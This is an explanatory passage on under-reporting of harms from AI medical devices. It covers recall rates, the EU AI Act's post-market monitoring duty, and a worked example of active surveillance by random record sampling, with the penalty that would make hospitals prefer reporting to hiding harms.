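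Recalls offer a partial check on adverse event reports, because a manufacturer can find a fault without anyone reporting an injury. AI devices had less than half the rate of adverse event reports, but their recall rate was 4.0%, close to the 4.4% for all devices. This is consistent with users reporting a smaller share of the problems with AI devices, but the evidence is weak because there were only five recalls. The FDA warns that a report doesn't prove the device caused the harm.

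The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk AI systems after sale and report serious incidents. This legal duty should increase the share of known incidents that companies report, but they can't report incidents nobody has recognised. Gasser and colleagues also warn that companies may learn to predict the monitoring. They cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that methods for monitoring AI after release were still at an early stage and lacked even agreed terms.

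Active surveillance means looking for harm instead of waiting for reports. In the example of the hospital with 100 harms, suppose an inspector examines a random tenth of patients' records each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms the hospital reports | 20 | 10 |
| Harms the inspector finds in a tenth of the records | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, harms the hospital had reported | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated total harms | 100 | 100 |
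| Estimated share reported | 20% | 10% |

The inspector's sample shows that reporting fell but harm didn't. The sample is imprecise, because finding 10 harms in it is consistent with a true total of about 50 to 180. A regulator would therefore do better to combine samples from many hospitals. The sample also misses any harm that was never recorded.

The sample also lets a regulator penalise hospitals for hiding harms instead of for reporting them. If a hospital loses $5,000 in payments for each harm it reports, and an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of finding an unreported harm, the penalty for hiding one must be more than $50,000 to make reporting worthwhile. If the hospital loses nothing by reporting, a much smaller penalty is enough.
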